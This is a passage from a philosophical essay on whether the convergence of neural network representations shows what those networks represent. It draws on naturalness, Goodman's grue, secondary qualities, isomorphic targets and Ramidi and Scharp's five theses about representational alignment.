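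Convergence could help by showing which relations are natural. If networks with different designs and different data keep settling on the same similarity relations, those relations are less likely to be a quirk of any one network. The networks' agreement would support the claim that they represent T only indirectly, as a sign that the relations are natural and therefore better candidates for what the networks represent. This is probably the best case for letting convergence influence the choice of target.

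Naturalness still leaves some ties, because both the friends and the seasons are natural enough. Worse, it can favour the wrong target. Williams argues that if the world is complex enough and our language simple enough, Lewis's proposal may fix reference quite definitely to the wrong things. Take the ring of friends. The four carbon atoms in a cyclobutane molecule also form a ring, each bonded to its two neighbours. Chemical bonding is surely a more natural relation than acquaintance, so if only fit and naturalness counted, a drawing of the four friends would be a drawing of the molecule.

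Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis held a theory with this consequence. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that "meaning = use plus naturalness" is not Lewis's theory, and that the correct reading is safe from Williams's challenge. In "Putnam's Paradox", Lewis says it would be better to start with beliefs and desires than with words, though he thinks this would only move the problem.

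Causal history and naturalness together determine what a representation represents better than either does alone. Causal history excludes the molecule, which had no influence on the drawing. Dogs-or-dim-horses did influence the network, but naturalness counts against them because they form a less natural class than dogs. Something like this combination may well be right. Convergence would then be evidence of a common cause and an uncertain sign of natural relations.

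### What networks could agree on without finding nature's joints

Ramidi and Scharp illustrate the uncertainty with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue". An object is grue if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. Yet we expect other emeralds to be green, not grue.

Whether "green" or "grue" has the simpler definition depends on the words one starts with, so "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition has two halves and mentions a date. Goodman introduced "bleen" to show this. It applies to things that are blue and observed before 2050, or green and not observed before 2050. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue and observed before 2050, or bleen and not observed before 2050. Ramidi and Scharp suggest that many ordinary words might need similarly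 awkward definitions in terms of whatever is fundamental.

Every picture in today's training sets dates from before 2050, so any network that fits "green" also fits "grue". A defender could point out that a network which receives no dates would respond to a green leaf in 2051 just as it does now. This doesn't show that the response would be correct, because it would be a mistake if the network's state had been about grue all along.

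The networks' convergence shows that they share a bias toward grouping things by green. Most of us are confident that this grouping is better, but we did not learn that from the networks. Less artificial cases arise whenever two properties always occur together in the data. If every photographed wolf stood in snow, a thousand networks could converge on the same state, and we still wouldn't know whether it represented wolves or wolves in snow.

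Networks can also agree about features that depend on the perceiver, which philosophers call secondary qualities. Ramidi and Scharp recall John Locke's experiment in which someone warms one hand and cools the other, then puts both into room-temperature water. The water feels cold to the warmed hand and warm to the cooled one. If everyone kept their hands in hot water all day, everyone would agree that the room-temperature water was cold. Their agreement would be real and have a common cause, but the coldness would depend on the state of their hands as well as on the water. The circle of hues depends in a similar way on human eyes.

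Comparing different observers can sometimes separate what is objective from what is peculiar to an observer, as another of Ramidi and Scharp's examples shows. A rise from 5 °C to 10 °C seems to make a day twice as hot, but the same rise in Fahrenheit is from 41 to 50. The day is hotter on both scales, but "twice as hot" only in Celsius. If the temperature then rises to 20 °C (68 °F), the first rise is half the second on both scales, since 5/10 = 9/18. If networks differed as much as these scales do, the relations they still shared would be good candidates for objective ones. But this only removes the peculiarities on which the networks differ, just as comparing two Celsius thermometers would not reveal that "twice as hot" depends on the scale.

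Another difficulty is that the same things stand in different natural relations at different levels of description. Vos (2021), in *Structuralism and the Quest for Lost Reality*, discusses how a physical system comes to have a structure, given that a model is mathematical and the system is not. Realists may answer that the world has its own intrinsic structure. Vos objects with an example from Roman Frigg and James Nguyen. An engineer modelling an aeroplane wing does not try to match the most fundamental structure of its matter, so that structure cannot be what makes the model good.

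A physical system has too many structures, a problem Frigg and Nguyen call the curse of abundance. Their own solution adds a "structure-generating description", which selects the parts and relations that matter for a purpose. Vos finds such solutions promising but unsatisfying for anyone who wants to explain the link between model and world entirely in terms of structure. *Margot's Shortform* also lists reduction, the attempt to derive one level of description from another, among four reasons to doubt that AI systems will converge on one objective model of reality.

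A lungfish is closer to a cow than to a salmon by ancestry, but closer to the salmon by shape and habitat. Both relations are real, and a biologist might need either. If many vision models placed the lungfish beside the salmon, their agreement would suggest that they track shape or habitat, but it would not show that similarity in shape or habitat is a more natural relation than ancestry.

Koepke and colleagues describe a similar plurality using *Umwelt*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the perceptual world he believed each species has. A tick's world consists largely of differences in warmth, and a bat's of echoes. Koepke and colleagues think vision and language models likewise have overlapping but distinct Umwelten, and that a comparison across modalities measures how well one can translate between "two differently organized maps" rather than how close both are to a common form.

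This complicates the use of convergence as a sign of naturalness, though it need not count against realism, since the warmth and the echoes both exist. Vision models converge with one another on fine structure, and so do language models, but the two fine structures differ. If convergence indicates which relations are natural, it picks out a different set in each modality, and the relations shared by both are mostly coarse.

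Isaac does without specially natural relations by arguing that the relations that matter are those we have already accepted as candidates when we choose how to model something. Hubel and Wiesel's projector and screen limited what they could discover in the scene, just as a scientist's methods and mathematics limit what a theory can express. We can then know only structure, but the claim is not empty, because our choices have settled which structure is in question. This explains well how researchers study a network's target. But it makes the target depend partly on their choices, so it cannot show that the network has one target independently of what they choose.

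### Does irregular structure help?

Asymmetry in a structure removes some ties between matchings with a single target, as the success of unpaired matching suggests, but it doesn't decide between isomorphic targets. The ring of four has eight perfect matchings with the friends and eight with the seasons, or 16 in all. A structure with no symmetry except the identity still has one perfect matching with each isomorphic target, so two such targets leave two readings.

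Even so, a rich structure makes coincidences less likely. If any two of four items are either related or not, the items can form only 11 different patterns, so it is unsurprising that friends, seasons and carbon atoms share one. Ten items can form about 12 million patterns. A table of graded distances among thousands of items is far more distinctive, and a natural but unconnected domain is extremely unlikely to have the same table, which in practice rules out rivals like the seasons.

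Two kinds of rival target remain. Contrived targets, such as the one that swaps dogs and trucks, fit any table because someone built them to fit it. Others match because they are causally connected to the target. Dogs, pictures of dogs and what people write about dogs may share much of one pattern because each influences the next, and adding detail does not separate them if that detail carries over from each to the next.

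Vision and language models also share mainly coarse structure, so the argument from richness is stronger for two text encoders, whose fine structure matches. But these encoders lack the separate causal chains that made agreement across modalities informative.

### Five claims and a more modest one

Ramidi and Scharp distinguish five theses that discussions of convergence often run together.

| Thesis | What it claims about the networks' common structure | What it depends on |
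|---|---|---|
| Representational Alignment | There is one | None of the others |
| Convergent Alignment | It is growing | Representational Alignment |
| Alignment Accuracy | It represents the world accurately | Representational Alignment |
| Increasing Accuracy | It is becoming more accurate | Alignment Accuracy |
| Platonic Representation | It represents the fundamental structure of reality | Alignment Accuracy |

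They defend only the first, reject the last, and take no stand on the other three. The dependencies show which evidence bears on which claim. Even conclusive evidence that alignment grows with model size would support only Convergent Alignment, since a structure can spread among networks without becoming more accurate, and vice versa.

Isomorphic targets are a problem for Alignment Accuracy even without any claim about fundamental reality. A structure can be accurate or inaccurate only about something. If T and T′ are isomorphic, the shared structure fits both equally well, so calling it an accurate representation of T presupposes that T is the target. Some independent fact about causes, function or naturalness must first determine which one is the target.

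Ramidi and Scharp argue against the Platonic thesis using secondary qualities, words for things that do not exist, and moral words such as "good", which many philosophers think describe nothing fundamental. These examples count against the claim that everything in the shared structure is fundamental. They do not count against the claim that some of it is about ordinary things, since a state can be about dogs even though dogs are not fundamental.

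Landau and Keren describe a more modest reading, in which the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. *Reality and Practice* (2026) makes a similar point about the mathematics. The argument compares networks only by the relations among their vectors, and the endpoint it identifies is a statistic of how often observations occur together. *Reality and Practice* calls the Platonic picture of reality an addition that this mathematics does not require.

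The modest reading doesn't have to choose between isomorphic targets, because two processes with the same statistics have the same statistical model. It is also less empty than the claim Newman attacked. His objection works when any relation may count, but here the relation is specified as co-occurrence in the data, and anyone can test whether a network has captured it. A network could fail this test, and two networks could pass it for different data.

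The reading gives up any claim about which things lie behind the data. *Reality and Practice* appeals instead to human activity, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. On this view, categories are useful ways of compressing experience, and their members have overlapping resemblances but no common essence. Pictures and words fit together because people use both while dealing with the same physical constraints. The shared geometry is then a snapshot of a practice that changes over time. Huh and colleagues expect networks to approach a fixed endpoint as they improve, but if the practice keeps changing, the endpoint will change too.
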